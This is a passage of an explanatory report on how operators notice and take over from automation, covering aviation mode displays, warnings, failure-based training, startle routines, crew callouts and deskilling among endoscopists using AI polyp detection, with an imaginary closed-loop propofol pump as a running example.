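The FDA's guidance is not binding, and "should" in it marks a recommendation. Manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the underlying law, which does require them to verify and validate their designs. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning in the guidance, but it does ask manufacturers of learned controllers to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training data represent the intended patients.

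The FDA lists the 2023 document as final and has since attached a note alerting manufacturers to revised quality management rules. These rules took effect on February 2, 2026, and incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. They apply to medical devices in general, and the FDA considers them substantially similar to the old ones. They do not add the missing guidance on learned controllers or specify how long a clinician should have to take over.

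## Displays, sounds and touch cues that show who is in control

The FDA wants clinicians to be able to see which mode a device is in, but displaying the mode doesn't help if nobody notices it, as happened with the HOLD mode at San Francisco. Designers have tried to make mode changes more noticeable with vibrations, lights and highlighted numbers. They have also tried to show what the machine is about to do. Some of these designs helped pilots notice more changes in simulators, while the evidence for others is mainly that users liked them.

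### Why people miss a label

In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 publications and found that written labels, such as words or short codes, were the most common mode indicators in cars and cockpits. Displays do not share a vocabulary; car displays use words such as "assist" and "auto," while robot displays use "supervised," "supervisory" and "inspection."

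A pilot has to look straight at a label to read it and then remember what it implies. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2019) lists the steps a Boeing 777 pilot needs to find out whether the automation is controlling the speed. The pilot first reads the autothrottle's entry on the mode line. SPD means the autothrottle is controlling the speed, while HOLD and THR mean it is on but not controlling the speed. If the entry is HOLD or THR, the pilot has to read the entry for climbing and descending, remember whether that mode controls speed with the angle of the nose, and check that the autopilot is on. The speed itself is elsewhere on the display.

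Text is also poor at attracting attention. Sarter explains in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that peripheral vision is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. But a new abbreviation is a small change on a screen where the speed and altitude change constantly. Stress can also narrow the area in which people notice things, although this seems to affect pilots less because they are practised at dividing their attention.

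*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) pooled 35 flight simulator studies of rare events, such as an obstruction on the runway. How often pilots missed an event depended strongly on whether they expected it and where it appeared. An uncommanded mode change is often unexpected and away from where the pilot is looking. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports that 10 of 12 pilots failed to detect a wrong descent in time. Rosenkrans gives a figure of 11 out of 12 for what is apparently the same experiment.

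Adding information to a screen can make changes harder to notice. *Now you see it, now you don't* compared a conventional flight display with one that draws the surrounding terrain behind the instruments. Pilots of all ranks typically took seven seconds longer to detect a change on the display with terrain, and they made more errors. Showing terrain may still be worthwhile because it can help pilots avoid mountains, but these delays and errors could easily go undetected in a survey of pilots' preferences.

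### Vibrations and lights

Pilots can feel a vibration wherever they are looking. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested wrist vibrations with 21 flight instructors in a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. The instructors had to report uncommanded mode changes while doing other tasks, such as flying the aircraft and watching for traffic. A third of them were shown the changes only on the mode line, a third only by vibration, and a third by both. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist signalled different kinds of change.

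Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that instructors who had only the mode line noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the two groups with vibrations noticed nearly all of them. The vibrations cut response time from about five seconds to two in one case, and by about one second for most other events.

Sarter reports that the advantage was greatest when the instructors were busiest, and that the vibrations did not make them worse at following the flight path or detecting traffic. The instructors misidentified 7 of 168 changes, about 4 percent.

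The instructors sometimes missed a vibration on the arm they were using to move the controls. Vibrations from the aircraft could also hide the cue.

Each group had only seven people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The instructors were qualified pilots, but they averaged little more than 600 flight hours, and an airline captain might respond differently. They also knew they were supposed to report mode changes. On an ordinary flight, pilots relying on the mode line would probably notice fewer than 83 percent of unexpected changes, and a vibration might help them more than it did in the experiment.

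*Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) tested cues that pilots could see without looking directly at them. The study, run with instructor pilots in a simulator, compared the ordinary mode line with a more conspicuous version and with a strip along the bottom of both monitors. Different colors marked different kinds of change. Both new cues improved detection without harming performance on the other tasks, and pilots misidentified only 1 of 576 changes.

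But pilots with these cues still missed many changes, especially under high workload. One reason may be that modern flight displays typically contain moving objects similar in color to the cues. In a follow-up experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter, detection fell significantly when a cue appeared among such objects.

A stronger cue can interfere with the operator's main task. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing attention to an aircraft on a large screen. Movement worked better than color, even when the color was animated. Nobody missed a notification that used a pulsating box, concentric circles or a change in background opacity. However, the circles and the background change were intrusive and made people worse at their main task, so the pulsating box was the best compromise.

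All these cues help people notice a mode change, but they convey little about what the new mode does, which the Nagoya crew needed to know.

### Marking what the machine controls

Li and colleagues drew a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it, which put the information where pilots already look. Twenty participants with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a simulated Boeing 777 landing with and without the borders. They called out changes in speed and altitude and changes on the mode line.

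Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without them. Six entries on the mode line changed during the landing, so these averages are probably about 80 and 58 percent of the changes. Participants also rated the task less mentally demanding with the borders, at 51 out of 100 compared with 58 without them.

The result is encouraging, but participants only had to notice that the text had changed, not explain what the change meant. They were also watching a recording rather than flying, so they could not make a mode error. Li and colleagues warn that a conspicuous border might distract from other information on the display.

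The green box around a new entry on the 777's mode line disappears after 10 seconds, but these borders stay as long as the automation controls the value. At San Francisco, the border around the speed would presumably have vanished once the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was in HOLD. The crew would then have had to notice its absence, which may be harder than noticing something new. On the imaginary propofol pump, a border around the infusion rate in AUTO but not in HOLD would help distinguish the two modes, even if both still showed RUNNING.

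### What the machine will do next

A pilot who knows the current mode may still not know where it will take the aircraft. Rachid Hourizi at the University of Bath worked on a prototype flight display that makes the autopilot's target easier to see. If a pilot tells the autopilot to climb from about 10,000 to 20,000 feet, an arrow on the altitude scale points toward the new altitude. FlightGlobal's *Autopilot PFD cues 'reduce errors'* reports that pilots performed better with this kind of feedback, but a news story is weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

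NASA has tested displays that show predictions further into the future. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a system that uses the automation's current state and planned actions to calculate the aircraft's path for the next five minutes. It displays the path graphically, which can show the pilot the effect of mode changes before they happen.

*Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020), another NASA simulator study, compared two new displays with a flight deck modeled on the Boeing 787. One, called "Automation Does What?", was designed to make pilots more aware of the aircraft's future path. The other showed which automatic functions were on. The researchers recorded flight data and eye movements but compared the displays using guided discussion and pilots' comments.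 Such comments can help identify confusing symbols but are poor evidence that a display prevents errors.

*Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) explains why pilots might need a display showing which automated functions are on. The autopilot, the autothrottle and the two functions that follow the programmed route can each be on or off, which makes 16 combinations, and the indications of which are on are scattered across the cockpit. On American Airlines flight 903, the autothrottle disengaged by itself while the engines were at idle and the aircraft was leveling off. The aircraft slowed well below its minimum safe speed before the stall warning got the crew's attention.

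Sherry and Donnelly's proposed display appears whenever one of these functions switches on or off. If the pilot made the change, the display disappears after five seconds. If the automation made it, the affected part flashes for three seconds, and the display stays until the pilot touches the screen. Asking for confirmation only after changes the pilot didn't command should make pilots less likely to dismiss the message out of habit. Sherry and Donnelly describe a plan to test the design, but the proposal itself doesn't show that the design works.

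Randall Mumaw's *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021) reports that a handful of redesigned autopilot interfaces reduced or eliminated pilots' confusion and errors, but that interfaces in the newest airliners have changed little, partly because of the cost of redesign and certification. Mumaw therefore proposes adding a display that interprets the existing automation and shows what it will do next.

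Predictive displays can have drawbacks. In the 35 pooled simulator studies, flying with a "highway in the sky" (a path drawn on the display for pilots to follow) also had a large effect on how often pilots missed rare events. A test of a predictive display should therefore include events that the display does not predict.

In anesthesia, a display could show a drug's predicted effect. Suppose the propofol concentration in a patient's blood rises from 2 to 4 micrograms per milliliter and stays there, and the gap between the blood and brain concentrations halves every two minutes.

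| Minutes after the rise | Blood concentration | Predicted brain concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.75 |

If the patient is still too lightly anesthetized after two minutes, an anesthesiologist might give more propofol. A curve of the predicted brain concentration would show that half of the increase is still to come.

The pump could also draw its planned infusion rate as a line. When the brain-activity index is above its target, the line would rise in AUTO but stay flat in HOLD. When the index is on target, the line would be flat in both modes, so the pump would still need separate mode labels. The line could also show how close the pump is to its limit. For example, a pump running at 50 milliliters per hour and rising by 2 every minute would reach a maximum of 60 in five minutes.

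Such forecasts depend on a model of the patient and can't anticipate the surgeon's next cut. If a learned controller no longer changes, software could produce a forecast by running the controller on a simulated patient. But if the real patient is unlike the simulated ones used in training, the dose and the forecast could both be wrong, and the display would falsely reassure the anesthesiologist.

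### Warnings that ask someone to take over

Sound and touch can reach an operator who isn't looking at the display. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, people took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request or no request.

However, cues that engage more than one sense do not always improve the operator's response. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues describe a driving study in which a sound combined with a dashboard symbol did not communicate the mode efficiently. In another study, touch feedback through the steering wheel made drivers' responses worse. Aircraft noise can drown out spoken messages, and pilots have rejected sound as the main way to announce modes.

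A 2026 experiment with motorcyclists also found no clear benefit. In *A Second Pair of Eyes*, Van Heuvelen and Bazilinskyy tested a helmet that warned of hazards with lights at the edge of vision, sounds or both. Thirteen people rode through 16 simulated scenarios, and the cues had no significant effect on reaction time (P = 0.33) or safety margins (P = 0.42). With so few riders, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. It also tested hazard warnings for people who were already in control, so it is only indirect evidence about takeovers.

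An early warning gives the operator time to prepare, but it is more likely to be false. Suppose the pump loses its brain-activity signal in 10 of 100 operations. Its designers could set an alarm to sound when the signal disappears, or two minutes earlier, when its quality starts to fall. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Time of warning | Signal losses detected | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true |
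|---|---|---|---|
| When the signal disappears | 10 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Two minutes earlier | 9 of 10 | 41 | 18% |

If four out of five early warnings were unnecessary, an anesthesiologist would probably start to ignore them, as participants did with false alarms in the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues. The pump could instead give a quiet cue when the signal weakens and a louder one when it disappears. Sarter describes a similar idea from 1988, the likelihood alarm, which indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, it was better than an ordinary alarm at helping operators decide whether to interrupt their work.

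In a 1999 study by McFarlane, which Sarter also describes, people were most accurate at a continuous task when they could negotiate when to deal with an interruption, but they risked leaving it too late. When they had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruption promptly but made more errors in the continuous task. An anesthesiologist placing a breathing tube might reasonably postpone a warning about a weak signal, but not one about a pump that has stopped.

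A sudden alarm can also startle the person who has to respond. French investigators thought startle played a major part in the loss of control of Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected. A quieter, earlier cue might reduce startle when the system can detect a problem in advance, but it can't help with a sudden failure.

A warning that states its cause can save the operator from searching for it. An anesthesiologist who saw "HOLD: no brain signal, rate fixed at 40" would know what failed and what the pump was doing. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues describe research on robots suggesting that explaining the conflict may work better than adding a second alarm when an operator has ignored the first. The approach showed promise but needed refinement. Long explanations also take time to read, so a designer might put the required action first and the details below it.

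### Preferences, performance and design rules

Users can like a display that does not reduce their errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a survey in which pilots clearly preferred pictograms for showing modes, and some said that automatic changes were more obvious. But the pilots were looking at still pictures, under no pressure and with no aircraft to fly, so the survey could not show whether they would notice a change in flight.

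A more realistic test has a similar limitation. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. The drones navigated with a conventional search algorithm, not a learned one. When a pilot took control of a drone, a yellow marker identified it on the maps and the word "Manual" appeared on a status board. Pilots rated the system's usefulness at 5.3 out of 7 and their intention to use it at 6. The study didn't compare the display with another, so these ratings can't show whether the mode cues prevented errors.

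The pilots also had trouble keeping track of larger fleets. Their average score on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.61 with 15, although the larger fleets also had more navigation faults. An earlier version of the display zoomed in automatically on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this made them lose sight of the wider mission. The final version zoomed more gently.

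*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, published in December 2025, offers 14 design rules based on 120 articles. Under its rule on modes, a system should clearly signal each mode change and always display the current mode. Under another rule, the system should interrupt users no more forcefully than necessary, because a misleading interruption can do more harm when it is forceful. In order of increasing force, the system can display information, highlight it, recommend an action, require acknowledgment or take control.

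On the imaginary pump, these rules might lead to a permanent HOLD label, a highlighted infusion rate and an alarm that requires acknowledgment only if nobody responds to a quieter cue. The rules are plausible but still need testing. Two groups of practitioners, with 8 and 13 members, used them to evaluate technologies and suggested improvements. Their feedback can show whether designers find the rules usable, but not whether the resulting displays reduce operators' mode errors.

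Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed research on mode awareness in cars, aircraft and robots, and found weaknesses in the evidence from all three. Most experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. The only long-term study they found of mode awareness in everyday use followed Tesla drivers for six months. Researchers often tracked people's eyes, which can show that someone looked at a label but not that they understood it.

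The review also found that many indicators were too simple to represent everything the automation could do, but more detailed ones risked overloading the user. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues suggest using software to predict conflicts between the user and the machine, so that the display has to cover fewer situations. They doubt that prediction could replace mode indicators completely, particularly in mixed traffic, where the software would also have to predict what other people will do. And if the software responds to a predicted conflict by moving tasks between the user and the machine, the user has another mode change to notice.

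## Training and procedures that prepare operators for handoffs

An operator who notices a mode change still has to know what to do, and may not have faced a real failure for months. Small simulator experiments suggest that some kinds of practice help. Much of the evidence on procedures, such as calling out each mode change, comes from accidents in which crews followed them or failed to.

### Why experience and warnings aren't enough

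The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the person's manual tasks. In one experiment it cites, people with several tasks became most complacent when the automation was consistently reliable, but its reliability made no difference to people with only one task. The shift can be a sensible use of time, because checking a reliable machine usually reveals nothing new.

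Operators who check a machine less often take longer to discover that it has failed. An anesthesiologist who checks a pump every two minutes will find a silent failure after one minute on average, while one who checks every ten minutes will take five.

### Letting the machine fail in practice

People trust a machine much less after seeing it fail, so a failure during training might make them check it more often. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers scripted the aid's mistakes, so it was not a learned system.

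All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, and it handled nine faults correctly before missing one.

| Measure | Saw missed alarms in training | Only warned about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute when no fault was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
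| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |

The warning alone did little, since four out of five students given only the warning overlooked the first missed alarm. They then seem to have learned from that one real failure what the other group had learned in training, but in a hospital the first failure could involve a patient.

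The training did not protect the students from a different failure, which was acting on a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the session, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who did had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment. Participants who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed, so Bahner and colleagues think training should include failures of each main function. For the imaginary propofol pump, a trainer would need to simulate both a lost signal, which puts the pump in HOLD, and a plausible but false index,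 which leaves it in AUTO.

In *Misuse of automation*, a later study from the same laboratory, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen a failure. Failures again had a strong effect on how people used the aid.

These results come from a laboratory task, and in the missed-alarm experiment the students took the test on the same day as the training. The results can't show whether an anesthesiologist would still check a pump more often after six months without a failure. The students who had seen missed alarms also requested about a third more readings, and this extra checking takes time.

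### Practicing for surprise

Pilots already practice emergencies, but standard checks use predictable scenarios. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail at a certain speed can prepare the response without working out what is wrong.

PsyPost (2018) describes an experiment in which Annemarie Landman and colleagues made practice less predictable. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each practiced 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Half of the pilots knew what would fail and repeated the same failure several times in a row. When the others first met each problem, they knew only that something would go wrong. For this group, the researchers also varied the order of the failures, their timing and the wind.

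In the test, one engine lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had to land with uneven thrust, which neither group had practiced. Those whose training had been unpredictable used the throttle and airspeed more effectively, although they had taken longer to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance during training might therefore have chosen the wrong one.

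In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and the two groups did equally well. Unpredictable practice seems to have helped pilots apply what they had learned about engines and rudders, but not diagnose an unrelated fault. With ten pilots in each group, though, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. All the tests took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

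A different approach is to teach a routine for the first moments after a surprise. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots to take a deep breath and relax, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, and then make and carry out a plan. They gave 12 others a control training. The pilots who learned the routine rated it 4 out of 5 and made better decisions than the control group in four surprising scenarios, but their immediate responses were worse, and they sometimes used the routine at the wrong moment.

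That trade-off matters when operators have only seconds. A breathing exercise could help an anesthesiologist who has several minutes to find out why a pump stopped, but a pilot close to a stall has to lower the nose first. Some pilots also found that the routine added too much work. In *Easy as ABC*, the researchers then tested a simpler version that tells pilots to fly the aircraft before they breathe and check.

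In *Startle Effect Management* (2018), Field, Boland and colleagues evaluated similar training for the European Union's aviation safety agency. Pilots rated the technique 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more observations in the simulator, but the researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition for a lasting effect. Calling out more observations is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and the pilots' ratings are even weaker evidence that the training works.

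In the pooled studies described earlier, drivers' second takeover in an experiment was one second faster than their first. They may have been faster partly because they expected another request, and a faster takeover is not always better. A trial of takeover practice should therefore measure how well drivers control the car, and test them again weeks later with a takeover they don't expect.

### Calling out mode changes

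Many airlines ask pilots to call out each change on the mode line, so that one pilot reads it and the other hears it. A callout should help if only one pilot has missed the change, but it can't help if both have, as happened with HOLD at San Francisco.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked pilots' eyes in 2006 and found that crews relied little on the mode line to keep track of the automation. They used various other strategies, and paid the mode line very little attention when they weren't expecting a change. A procedure that starts with reading the mode line is therefore least dependable when a change is unexpected, which is when operators need it most.

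A second pilot may also look in the same places as the first. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis analyzed eye-tracking data from 375 flight segments before the final approach. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying spent much less time looking at the attitude indicator and more time on the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way instead of covering what the pilot flying neglected.

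Suppose each pilot misses 35 percent of mode changes, which is in the middle of Boeing's range. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same change about 12 percent of the time. If they always missed the same changes, that figure would be 35 percent, and the second pilot would add no protection. An airline could reduce the overlap by giving the two pilots different instruments to watch at busy moments.

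A crew can call out a mode correctly without acting on what it means, as happened when the captain at Nagoya named go-around mode several times and when a copilot on Air France 447 read out "alternate law." Adding the consequence to the callout, as in "HOLD, no speed control," would at least require the speaker to know what the mode does.

### Agreeing who has control, and when to take it

A crew can also agree in advance on who takes control and what they will say. The Air France copilot's "I have the controls" made clear who was flying. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had no clear rule about whom to obey, although compliance data from later years show that a clear rule is not enough by itself.

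In an operating room, a trainee and a supervising anesthesiologist may both see the pump enter HOLD and each assume that the other will deal with it. They could agree at the start that the trainee will take over the pump, say "I have the propofol" and keep control of it until the supervisor repeats those words. The phrase should name the task because one person might take over the drug while the other handles the airway.

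Operators who have a fixed trigger for taking over have one less decision to make when time may already be short. Many airlines, for example, tell crews to abandon a landing if the speed, descent rate or engine power is outside set limits at a certain height. A trigger works only if someone checks for it and is willing to act on it. The Asiana crew continued their approach even though they passed 500 feet with the engines at idle and the aircraft descending much too fast.

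Its threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose, as an invented example for the pump, that the brain-activity signal disappears for more than 15 seconds six times in an average operation, but for more than a minute only once. Suppose also that the anesthesiologist forgets to return the pump to AUTO after 5 percent of takeovers.

| Take over when the signal has been missing for | Takeovers per operation | Chance of forgetting AUTO at least once |
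|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 6 | 26% |
| 1 minute | 1 | 5% |

The later trigger avoids five handoffs and most of the chances for a mode error. But during a long signal loss, nobody adjusts the dose for another 45 seconds. A hospital might choose the later trigger for propofol, which acts slowly, and an earlier one for a drug that supports blood pressure.

### Keeping up manual skill

Taking over also requires the skill to do the task by hand. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

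Airline pilots fly often, but classical automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practiced with the autopilot and flight director both off. The pilots' basic control of the aircraft was mostly sound, although in one of the two manual conditions they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds during go-arounds.

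The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the task without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then introduced three failures. With one exception, the pilots always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was.

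| Failure | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures. That would fit the results of the experiment on unpredictable training.

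Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation does. That is plausible, but they tested each pilot only once, so the study can't show that anyone's skills had declined. Some pilots may have been less attentive that day.

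Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, and think computer-based simulators could provide it. They are less sure that people can learn to monitor more actively, because it is hard to pay attention to a machine that seldom fails. If the same pattern holds in anesthesia, a clinician who has used closed-loop systems for a year will still be able to set a pump by hand but may be slower to work out the right dose.

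### What happened to endoscopists

The most widely discussed medical evidence on lost skill concerns a learned image detector that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It advises the doctor but controls nothing. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced the software in late 2021. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards the software was on for some days and off for others, and on days without it the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of patients.

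The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear whether the software caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have corrected for. The study also did not record how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how many they find.

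The doctors' workload also increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have distorted the comparison. They also note that the centers with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen when unusually high rates return to normal.

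With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also lower than before they had the software, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, as most trials suggest, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors had become less careful even with help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the time available for each one.

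*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before and while they used a similar learned system, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it again |
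|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on alternate days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. But for the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while they regularly have help and recover once it is gone. If so, a hospital that switches a machine on and off from day to day would face a greater risk than one that removes it for good.

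A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation because only half of the examination rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence is mixed. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

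### Which practices have the best support

The table ranks the practices from the strongest evidence to the weakest. A dash means that the studies described here give no result.

| Practice | Errors and quality of control | Speed | Users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine failures in training | Far fewer overlooked failures of the kind practiced, but no protection against another kind | – | – |
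| Unpredictable practice | Better control in a related surprise, no difference in an unrelated one | Slower diagnosis during practice | – |
| Routine for surprises | Better decisions, worse immediate responses | – | 4 out of 5 |
| Repeated takeovers by drivers | – | One second faster the second time | – |
| Regular manual practice | Indirect evidence that unused thinking skills fade | – | – |
| Callouts, control rules and fixed triggers | Mainly accidents and observation | – | – |

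Training that includes machine failures ranks first because two experiments support it and it reduced the most important error in a silent handoff, failing to notice that the machine has stopped doing its job. Unpredictable practice is a close second because only one experiment supports it, though that experiment tested airline pilots instead of students. Callouts and agreed rules rank low because they lack controlled tests, but they require few resources and may still be worth using.

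The closed-loop anesthesia and ventilation trials described earlier did not compare ways of training staff or count errors at handoffs, so a hospital that adopts any of these practices for such machines is relying on results from spacecraft simulations, cockpits and cars. The hospital could test the practices by randomly assigning staff to different training, then simulating a sensor failure months later and recording who notices, how quickly, and what they do.
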